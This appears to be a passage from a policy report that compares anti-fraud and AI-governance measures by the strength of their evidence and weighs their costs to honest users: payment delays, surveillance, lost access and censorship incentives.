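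| Advertiser verification | c, p | Fairly good, from Meta's own tests | Other countries, rented accounts |
| Repayment by banks | m | Moderate, with no control group and a possible rise since | Payments abroad, cryptocurrency |
| Labels on AI political ads | r | Moderate in experiments, weak in real campaigns | Unlabelled ads, outside groups |
| Defender-first access | m | Moderate, from counts of fixed flaws | Organisations slow to install fixes |
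| Government review before release | m | Almost none in public | Open-weight and foreign models |
| Agreements to pace AI development | The payoff from racing | Theory only | Companies and states outside the agreement |

The measures with better evidence mostly act on money or access to an audience, partly because payments leave records that researchers can count. The comparison may therefore undervalue review and pacing agreements, which are meant to prevent rare disasters. A government could reasonably adopt either on weak evidence if the possible harm is large enough, but it should decide at the start what it will measure and when it will drop it if the benefit doesn't appear.

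### What honest users pay

Interventions that catch unscrupulous users also slow down everyone else. In the year after Britain's repayment rule began, about £116 of every £1 million that people sent through its main instant payment system went to scammers. Suppose a bank delays the most suspicious 1% of the money, and this catches half the money going to scammers. Only £58 of every £10,000 it delays would be going to scammers. Singapore's banks must hold some transfers for at least 24 hours when an account is emptying quickly, and the government admits that this has inconvenienced legitimate customers. A day's delay can matter for a house purchase, even if it may not for a holiday booking.

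Choosing which payments to hold requires surveillance. British firms have added behavioural analytics and profiles of how each customer normally pays, and most of the customers they monitor will never encounter a scammer. Advertiser verification creates a record of who paid for a message, which helps the police trace fraudsters but would also help police in a repressive country trace dissidents. A platform can reduce this risk by checking advertisers' identities without publishing them and deleting the documents after the check, though it then has less to give investigators.

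Some people lose access altogether. A bank that has to repay losses may drop customers who look risky, a concern payment firms raised with Frontier Economics. The cost also falls unevenly among the firms. For most of the firms Frontier examined, yearly repayments fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one they rose by 2.6%. A new competitor may not survive a bad year that a large bank could absorb. Verification costs also weigh more heavily on small advertisers. If passing a check costs $500 in paperwork and staff time, a national retailer will hardly notice, but a craft seller who expects to earn $400 from the ad will give up.

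Censorship is a danger wherever a company faces a penalty for leaving material up and none for taking it down. California's platform law would have created that incentive during an election, when a campaign whose genuine video disappears for three days can't get the time back. A fair rule would also penalise wrongful removals and require a person to answer appeals quickly. A similar rule could require each bank to publish how many honest payments it stopped and for how long, so customers could see how much inconvenience the protection causes.
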